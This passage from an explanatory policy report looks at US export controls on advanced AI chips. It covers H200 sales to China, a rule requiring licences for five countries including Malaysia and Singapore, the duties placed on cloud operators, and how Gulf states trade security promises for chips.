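The decision whether to sell therefore depends partly on timing. Selling H200s to China would add a large amount of computing power there within months. Banning them might give Chinese chipmakers more money and customers later, but Beijing will support those chipmakers either way. On present evidence, sales look more certain to increase China's computing power soon than to do Huawei lasting harm.

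### What host countries gain and lose

Controls on China brought data centre business to Southeast Asia, and the November rule puts some of it at risk. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for advanced AI chips because the US government considers the risk of diversion there above normal. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates on enforcement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and that companies could be added to the Entity List.

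A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If this tighter oversight persuades Washington to grant licences quickly, Malaysia may keep much of its data-centre industry, though with fewer Chinese customers.

Companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to their own data centres in these five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports. This favours Microsoft or Amazon over a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor serving the same customers. The rule may make diversion less likely, but it also gives host governments a reason to suspect that Washington is protecting American cloud companies. Singapore may feel this most strongly, because it signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same month that Washington put it on the list.

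Operators also have to ask who their customers' customers are. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Without it, an operator may lose access to new chips, but if it ends a contract early, it may owe the customer damages.

The Gulf states have been trading security promises for chips. The AI Diffusion rule would have capped the United Arab Emirates' supply, so its withdrawal removed a serious obstacle to the country's plans for large data centres. The Emirates still need American licences, as they have since 2023. In February 2026 the Emirati AI company G42 announced a framework for securing American chips (cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). A Gulf operator that can prove who uses its chips could attract customers from Southeast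 Asia, where licences have become uncertain, but it would have to give up large Chinese customers unless the US government licensed them.
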